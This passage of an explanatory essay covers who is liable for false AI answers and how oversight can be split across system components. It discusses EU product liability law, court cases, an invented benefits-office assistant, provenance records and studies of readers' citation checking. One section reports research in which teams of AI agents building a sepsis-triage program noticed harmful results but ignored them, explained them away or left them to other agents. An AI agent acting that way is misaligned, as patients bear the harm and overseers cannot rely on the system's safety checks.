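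Sanctions against the lawyer protect the court and the other side, but they don't make the tool accurate. The developer's duty to its customer has to be settled in a separate dispute.

### Makers of software components

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive deals with components directly. It covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It expressly counts software as a product, including AI systems, whether the software runs on the customer's device or in the cloud. Someone harmed by a defective product does not have to prove that the maker was careless.

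A component can be physical, digital, or a service that the product needs to work, such as the live traffic data in a navigation system. If a defective component makes the whole product defective, its maker is liable alongside the product's maker, provided that the component was integrated or connected under the product maker's control. The injured person can claim the full amount from either maker. This is a practical answer to the problem of many hands, because the injured person no longer has to wait while the two makers argue about how to divide the amount.

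A component's maker can avoid liability by showing that the defect came from the design of the finished product or from the product maker's instructions. This resembles the engineering rule that an output is correct if it was correct for the input. Makers remain liable for defects that arise after sale from software updates under their control. Open-source software is exempt if its developers supply it outside a commercial activity.

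Claims should also become easier to prove. A court can order a company to disclose evidence and presume a defect if the company refuses. It can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely.

But the directive will cover few false claims. It compensates individuals for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property unless it is used only for professional purposes, and loss of data that isn't used professionally at all. It doesn't cover damage to reputation or purely financial losses, so it wouldn't have helped the Munich publisher or Moffatt, and it wouldn't help someone who looks for work in the wrong month.

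Its preamble also states that information is not a product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice applied the old directive to a newspaper that had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. The court held that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. A company whose medical chatbot misstates a dose will probably cite this case. The patient can reply that a newspaper only carries advice, whereas the chatbot's software generated the wrong dose, and that software prone to inventing doses is defective. The patient's argument seems stronger, but courts have not settled the point yet.

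### What the rules encourage providers to build

| Rule | Who answers | What it gives providers reason to build |
|---|---|---|
| LG München I | The operator, at least once someone has complained | A comparison of each statement with its sources, and a complaints process that carries it out |
| LG Berlin II | Not the operator, for trademark use in a summary | Summaries that stay close to linked pages |
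| Hamm and *Moffatt* | The company that deploys the chatbot | Tests of likely questions before launch, and one record for policies and qualifications |
| *Walters* | The user bears more of the risk after clear warnings | Prominent warnings |
| Sanctions on lawyers | The lawyer who files the document | Links that open the cited case, if customers demand them |
| Product Liability Directive | The makers of the product and of the defective component | Logs, safe updates, and tests of components inside the finished product |

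Warnings cost the least of the items in this table and improve accuracy the least. A provider that could avoid liability with a warning alone would have little legal reason to pay for a better retriever. The Hamm court was also sceptical of warnings, pointing out that the clinic would hardly have installed a chatbot it expected patients to distrust.

Liability can also lead to crude fixes. The clinic's filter blocked the word "specialist" entirely, even though the clinic's website had advertised real specialists among its past and present staff. A patient who asked about one of them might no longer get a true answer. Checking each doctor's title against a list of qualifications would have blocked only the false claims.

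Under the Munich rule, a provider that combines sources and judges between them is more exposed to liability than one that quotes a single page and names it. A provider may therefore prefer quoting a bad page with attribution to writing its own careful synthesis. It may also decline to answer too often. If a wrong accusation costs a provider 99 times as much as a right one earns, it should answer only when it is more than 99% sure. Connor reports that some of the businesses Google's overview confused with the publisher really were dubious. People who search for those businesses need a warning.

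A good complaints process avoids much of this trade-off because it focuses checking on disputed claims. Grünecker recommends that providers trace outputs to their sources, investigate well-founded complaints, and correct or suppress any errors. The complainant often supplies the right answer, which automatic diagnosis lacks. The provider still has to test that answer, since a business can also dispute a true claim that it wants to hide. In the Munich case, the provider could have started by opening the law firm's article and seeing that it was about somebody else.

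## How to divide oversight among the components

By the time someone complains about a false claim, people may have acted on it. To catch errors earlier, a provider can test each component for the mistakes it tends to make, or it can check the finished answer. Network engineers faced the same choice decades ago, and *End-to-End Arguments in System Design* (Saltzer, Reed and Clark, 1984) made the classic case for checking the finished result.

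### The end-to-end argument

Their main example is a program that copies a file from one computer to another. A disk may misread the file, software may garble it, the network may lose part of it, and either computer may crash. The designer could add safeguards to every step. Alternatively, the receiving computer could read the finished copy back from its disk, calculate a checksum (a short number computed from the file's contents) and compare it with the original's. If the two differ, the program sends the file again.

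Saltzer and colleagues argue that the program needs this comparison however good the network is, because even a perfect network doesn't prevent errors from a faulty disk. Once the program makes the comparison, extra checks inside the network only save time by reducing the number of retries. The lower levels of a system also have less information. A network has no information about what a file is for, just as a database has none about why somebody wants a figure.

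A fault at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology shows what can happen without a final check. A network there checked data on every trip between gateways, the computers that link local networks, and application programmers assumed that these checks made transmission reliable. Then one gateway began swapping a pair of bytes, about once in every million bytes, while copying data within its own memory. The checks missed these errors because they covered only the trips between gateways. The errors corrupted source files of an operating system, and the files' owners had to compare them by hand with old listings.

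### No checksum for facts

The end-to-end argument works well for files because the final check takes little computation and is almost never wrong. A factual answer usually has no original to compare it with. Its final check is a verifier or a person, and either will miss some errors, so how many get through depends partly on how many reach that check.

For example, the verifier in the earlier calculation reduced the false share from 10% to 2.3%. If better components first halved the false share in the draft to 5%, the verifier would reduce it to 1.1%. With a checksum that missed one error in a billion, the same improvement would make no noticeable difference to accuracy.

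A final check also can't distinguish a well-supported answer from one that is correct by luck, such as a figure from memory that happens to be current. Rare errors are hard to find this way too. If a fault causes an error in one answer in 200, a random sample of 200 answers has a 37% chance of containing no example of it. A test aimed at the faulty component might reveal the fault with only a few questions.

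The case for testing components also relies on a weak assumption, that somebody can write down in advance what each one should produce. This is easy for a database of official figures but much harder for errors that arise between components, where each team may think another is responsible for the check.

Saltzer and colleagues accept that some lower-level checks are worth having. If a network loses one message in a hundred, a file of 500 messages arrives intact less than 1% of the time, and the program will spend most of its effort on retries. They suggest starting with whatever reliability is easy to provide, then measuring the errors that remain at the end. This is good advice for AI systems too, although their remaining errors reach users.

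It also matters where the "end" is. Programs on the ARPANET, an early computer network, got little use from its delivery confirmations because the sender needed to know whether the receiving computer had acted on the message. Likewise, an advice service succeeds only if the person does the right thing, and showing them a true statement doesn't guarantee that.

### A benefits assistant

Suppose a benefits office runs an assistant that answers questions about a rent supplement. The office, its rules and all the figures here are invented. A parent of two writes:

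> "I've been offered more hours and would take home 1,900 a month. Would I lose my rent supplement, and how soon do I have to tell you?"

Since 1 October, the income limit for this household has been 2,000 a month, up from 1,850. The limit applies to pay before tax. Pay of 1,900 after tax is about 2,300 before tax, so the parent would lose the supplement. Claimants have 10 days to report a change. The table lists, for each component, an error it could make with this question and how to find and correct that error.

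| Component | Characteristic error | Test that reveals it | Who can correct it | Record to keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Router | Answers from memory that the deadline is 30 days | Ask about facts that changed recently, and look for a lookup in the log | The engineers who set the routing rules | The choice for each claim: memory, lookup or decline |
| Retriever | Returns the page with the limit but not the page that defines income | Ask questions for which staff have marked every necessary passage, including exceptions | The search engineers, or the web editors if the page is unclear | The query, the passages returned and the version of the index |
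| Database | Returns the old limit of 1,850 | Compare every figure with the official rules whenever they change, and ask for missing figures to confirm that nothing comes back | The policy staff who own the figure | The value, its start date, its source and who entered it |
| Language model | Compares take-home pay with a limit on pay before tax | Supply all the right evidence and grade the conclusions | The team that chooses the model and writes its instructions | The complete input and output, and the model's version |
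| Citation step | Cites a page that doesn't support the claim, or one the model did not use | Check support, then change the figure in a test copy and ask again | The engineers who built the step | The passage linked to each claim, with a dated copy of the page |
| Verifier | Passes a false claim or blocks a true one | Submit true claims and real errors from this assistant, and count both kinds of mistake | The team that maintains the verifier | The evidence, the verdict and the verifier's version |

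Changing a figure and asking again is the method that Abbas and colleagues used to find claims that came from memory.

Now suppose the router looks up both facts, the database returns 2,000, and the retriever finds the page that states this limit. The model writes, "You would keep your supplement, because 1,900 is below the limit of 2,000." The citation supports the limit, and the verifier confirms that 1,900 is less than 2,000. The answer is wrong, but every team may be able to report a pass. No component test will check for this error unless somebody specified that the assistant must find out whether the parent's figure is before or after tax.

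An end-to-end test could find it, and a benefits office could build one from its past decisions. Staff could take 200 decided cases, write the question each claimant might have asked, and compare the assistant's answers with the decisions. They would first have to update the decisions to the current rules, or an assistant that still used the old limit would score well. Some decisions may also contain mistakes, so staff should examine disagreements instead of assuming that the assistant is wrong. Even if all 200 answers were right, the true error rate could be as high as about 1.5%, at the 95% confidence level.

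This test wouldn't reveal that the assistant had given the right deadline from memory, but the citation test in the table would. The office needs both kinds of test, because the end-to-end test can expose errors that nobody thought to list. Once staff understand such an error, they can add a component test for it, such as a set of questions that don't state whether the pay is before or after tax.

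### When each agent leaves the check to another

The programmers at MIT relied on the network's checks instead of making their own. AI agents that share a task can behave similarly. In *AI Organizations Are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that groups of agents met business goals better than single agents but were less aligned. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) investigated why.

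One study compared a single agent with a team of nine agents that used the same model. In the team, a manager divided the job into eight parts and gave each part to a coder. The researchers repeated the comparison with five Claude models, typically running each model about 30 times in each arrangement.

In one task, the agents had to write a program that decided which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The program was meant to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient, but no program could do both. The test had 100 patients, 28 of them with sepsis. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, so treating only the 27 sepsis patients needed to reach 95% brought the average to $1,445. The safety score was the share of sepsis cases the program caught.

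With Claude Mythos Preview, the team's program scored 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, recommending popular news articles without spreading misinformation, the gap was smallest for Mythos Preview, at 3 points, and was 12 to 17 points for the other models. A developer therefore can't predict how safely a team will behave by testing the model alone, or by testing the team on a different task.

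To look for a cause, Srinivasan and colleagues had a model read the transcripts and record whether any agent tested the finished program on real data, noticed harmful results, or tried to fix them. With Mythos Preview on the sepsis task, teams did all of these less often than single agents. Some agents noticed the harm but ignored it, explained it away or left it to another agent. Social psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility. The three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the average gap on the sepsis task but only 16% on the news task, where the result was not statistically significant. The sepsis result is a correlation, since the researchers observed these behaviours without controlling them.

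The team then tried several remedies. The table shows each remedy's average gain in safety score over the ordinary team, in percentage points, across all five models.

| Arrangement | Sepsis task | News task |
|---|---|---|
| Group chat for all agents | 12.5 (not significant) | 4.3 |
| Safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 (not significant) |
| Safety document | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| Safety lead and document | 31.8 | 8.5 |
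| Single agent, for comparison | 24.1 | 12.4 |

The safety lead was a coder responsible for the whole program and allowed to change any file. The safety document was a specification that the manager wrote before dividing the job. Each helped in some cases, but only the combination worked fairly reliably, and even then about a third of the gap remained on the news task. Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when their instructions emphasised safety. On the sepsis task, telling every coder that it was personally responsible for the whole system's safety did not close the gap either.

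These experiments used models from one company on software and consulting tasks, so they don't show how much checking a team of fact-finding agents would neglect. But they are a reason not to rely on a general instruction for every component to watch for errors. The benefits office could instead make one person responsible for the final answers and let that person order changes to any component. It could also write down what a correct answer requires, for example that the assistant must ask whether a claimant's pay is before or after tax.

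### How often readers check

Providers often leave the final check to the reader, as Google did in the Munich case. The best evidence on whether readers do check is a Pew Research Center study that recorded the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025.

Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, report that people clicked a source cited in an AI Overview on about 1% of visits to pages with an overview. They clicked an ordinary search result on 8% of those visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without an overview. They ended their browsing session after 26% of visits to pages with an overview and 16% of visits to pages without one. The differences held after the researchers accounted for the type of query and each person's habits. Sources were available to click, since 88% of the overviews cited at least three, according to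 Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025).

The 1% may be a little low, because the researchers reran the searches in April to see which pages had overviews and counted clicks only on the first three cited links. Many people also had no reason to check. Even so, if users check sources on only about one visit in a hundred, they can't catch many errors.

People's own accounts are more encouraging. In the survey behind Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), 4% of respondents in 27 markets said they always or often clicked through from chatbots to the original news sources. Only 9% of respondents used chatbots for news at all, so the 4% is roughly four in nine users. The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots but trust remains low* took it to mean that almost nobody clicks through. These users may be unusually interested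 in news, and survey respondents tend to overstate habits that sound responsible.

People seem not to open an answer's sources much, even when asked to judge its accuracy. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, had 12 students assess the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots. The highest click rate on sources was only about 12%, for ChatGPT, yet average satisfaction with most of the chatbots was above 4 out of 5. The sample was tiny, but in a survey reported in *GhostCite* (2026), 23 of 30 peer reviewers also said they did not thoroughly check the references in the papers they reviewed.

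Readers may also be less likely to check sources in the reports that most need checking. In the usage logs of a scientific research tool, links had an average click rate of 3.8% in reports that a language model rated as low quality and 5.5% in reports it rated as high quality, according to *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* (2026).

### Trust in citations that nobody opens

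Low click rates matter more because citations seem to raise readers' trust even when readers don't open them. *Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) reports a randomised experiment with 4,927 US adults, using text from Google's AI Overviews. Adding reference links made people trust the answers more and made them more willing to share them. The increase was the same whether the links were valid or were broken or invented. However, when the nine topics were analysed separately, the links had a significant effect on only three.

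A smaller trial had a slightly different result. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) let 303 people ask a chatbot their own questions and added zero, one or five citations to each answer. Some people got relevant citations, and others got random ones taken from earlier participants' questions. Even the random citations raised trust, but by less than the relevant ones. Perhaps a web address on an unrelated subject is easier to spot than a plausible invented one. Five citations raised trust no more than one did.

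People hovered over a citation to see its address in only 9.8% of the answers that had citations, and they gave the answers they checked lower trust ratings. The trial can't establish whether doubt prompted them to check or checking caused the doubt.

Outside the laboratory, answers with more irrelevant citations also tend to be rated higher. Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Search Arena*, collected more than 12,000 votes from people comparing two AI answers to their own questions. In a sample of about 800 conversations, users' preference for an answer rose almost as much with the number of irrelevant citations (coefficient 0.273) as with the number of supporting ones (0.285). This is a correlation, so some other feature of those answers may explain it.

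Experts seem harder to impress with citations. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) analysed 12,249 judgments by researchers who had access to the cited papers. An answer's chance of winning fell by 3.5 percentage points for each standard deviation increase in the number of citations, and rose by 1.8 points when the citations covered a wider variety of sources. *SciArena* (2025), which collected those judgments, found that its users preferred citations that were relevant and matched the text. They may have paid more attention to the citations because they knew the subject and had the job of comparing answers.

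Design can make some difference to how often people open sources. In *Not All Transparency Is Equal* (2025), participants clicked an average of 0.85 sources when they had to expand a list to see them, and 0.32 when they could preview a source by hovering over it. But most participants clicked none, and some of those who read a preview may have learned enough from it that they didn't need to click. Li and Aral found that highlighting the parts of an answer in which the AI had low confidence reduced trust, even if the display marked high-confidence parts too. A provider that wants people to trust its answers therefore has a reason to show many citations and hide where the AI has low confidence, whatever the quality of the answers.

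### Which claims merit a person's time

If most readers won't check, the office can pay staff to do it, but only for some claims. Let p be the chance that a claim is false after the automatic checks, s the chance that a reviewer would catch the error, H the cost of the harm if nobody does, and K the cost of the review. Ignoring delays and true claims that the reviewer wrongly rejects, a review is worthwhile if

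p · s · H > K

Here are invented figures for the benefits assistant, where a review costs 5.

| Claim | Chance it is false (p) | Chance of catching it (s) | Harm (H) | Expected benefit of review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The office opens at nine | 1% | 90% | 10 | 0.09 |
| You have 10 days to report a change (software inserts the number) | 0.2% | 90% | 300 | 0.54 |
| You would keep your supplement | 5% | 70% | 800 | 28 |

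Only the conclusion about the supplement is worth a person's time. Limiting review also makes it affordable. If the assistant gives 10,000 answers a week and each review takes five minutes, reviewing them all would take about 833 hours, the work of 21 full-time staff. If one answer in ten states a conclusion about somebody's entitlement, two people could review those answers.

Every answer takes the reporting deadline from the same record, so staff should check the deadline in that record rather than in the thousands of sentences that repeat it. If 5,000 answers a year use the record, one careful check of it has an expected benefit of 0.54 × 5,000, or 2,700.

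*A Discipline-Agnostic AI Literacy Course for Academic Research* (2026) teaches a simpler version of this rule. Students check every reference that a general chatbot generates, but only a 25% sample of the data that a specialised tool extracts from papers it can read directly. This matches effort to how often each tool goes wrong, but doesn't account for the harm an error could cause. Checking only 25% of medicine doses would leave three quarters of the errors in place. Sampling is better for estimating error rates. The office's figures for p may be wrong, so it should review a small random sample of its routine answers.

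How many errors a reviewer catches depends heavily on what the reviewer can see. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (2026), discussing legal research tools, argues that sources help only if users can check a claim against its evidence in the time they realistically have, and can act if the claim fails. A caseworker who sees only "You would keep your supplement" and a link will probably approve it. If the screen shows "1,900 (claimant's figure, tax status unknown) compared with 2,000 (before tax)", the mistake is obvious. The caseworker also needs a button that stops the answer and a way to report the fault to the person responsible.

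### Recording where a claim came from

To show the caseworker that comparison, the system must have recorded where both numbers came from. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops web standards, published a standard vocabulary for such records in 2013, called PROV. It has three basic types: an entity is a thing such as a document, a figure or a sentence; an activity is something that happens over time, such as a model call; and an agent is a person, organisation or program with some responsibility for what happened. Named relations connect them. For the income limit, the record might look like this:

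| From | Relation | To |
|---|---|---|
| The claim "the limit is 2,000" | `wasGeneratedBy` | Model call 52 |
| Model call 52 | `used` | Limit record, version 3 |
| The claim "the limit is 2,000" | `wasDerivedFrom` | Limit record, version 3 |
| Limit record, version 3 | `wasRevisionOf` | Limit record, version 2 |
| Limit record, version 3 | `wasAttributedTo` | The policy team |
| Model call 52 | `wasAssociatedWith` | The assistant |
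| The assistant | `actedOnBehalfOf` | The benefits office |

The difference between `used` and `wasDerivedFrom` matters for citations. Software can automatically record that a model call had version 3 in its input, but this doesn't show that the claim came from version 3. If software inserted the value, the office can safely record `wasDerivedFrom`. Otherwise, it should record only `used`, unless a test, such as changing the figure to see whether the claim changes, provides evidence of influence.

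PROV counts the assistant as an agent, but the last row of the table lists the organisation responsible for it. A provenance record doesn't show that anything in it is true. If the policy team typed the wrong limit, the record will correctly show where the figure came from, but the figure will still be wrong.

Its main advantage is that people can follow it in both directions. An engineer can trace a false claim back to the record behind it, and the office can trace a false record forward to every answer that used it. Suppose the policy team notices on 20 October that the database has contained the old limit all month. The office can list the answers from model calls that used the outdated version, pick out the households with incomes between 1,850 and 2,000, and write to the people who were wrongly told they would lose the supplement. Without such records, it could only publish a general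 notice and hope the right people read it.

### Keeping the source up to date

The policy team should maintain the limit because it decides or learns of changes first and has the authority to settle disputes. The company that supplies the assistant has neither advantage. Caseworkers and claimants will notice many errors, so they need an easy way to report them. The policy team should approve any change so that a mistaken complaint doesn't alter the answer for everyone.

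Each figure should have a named owner, a start date and a next review date. When the review date passes, the software can stop returning the figure, so that the assistant declines to answer instead of repeating an old value. The owner should keep earlier figures with their dates, because somebody who asks in November about a September payment needs the limit that applied in September.

The effect of a late update is easy to underestimate. If a limit changes once a year and the database is updated two weeks late, everyone who asks during those two weeks gets the wrong limit. The stored figure is right 96% of the time, but the share of correct answers may be lower because many people probably ask just after a change. Policy staff can prevent this delay by entering a new limit in advance with its start date.

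Changing the database may not be enough, because other parts of the system can hold old copies. The search index may contain the old web page, and the software may have saved answers to common questions. If the verifier checks claims against an old copy of the rules, it will block the corrected answer as false. After each change, staff should ask the assistant a question that depends on the new figure, through the public interface, and treat the correction as complete only when the answer is right.

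The office can't correct sources it doesn't own. If a charity's website gives the wrong deadline, the office can tell the charity and exclude the page from its own search, but a general chatbot may keep using the page. A general chatbot's provider has the same problem with millions of pages. For facts that can do serious harm when wrong, the provider could arrange to get updates directly from the offices that set those facts, and assign a staff member to make sure the updates arrive.
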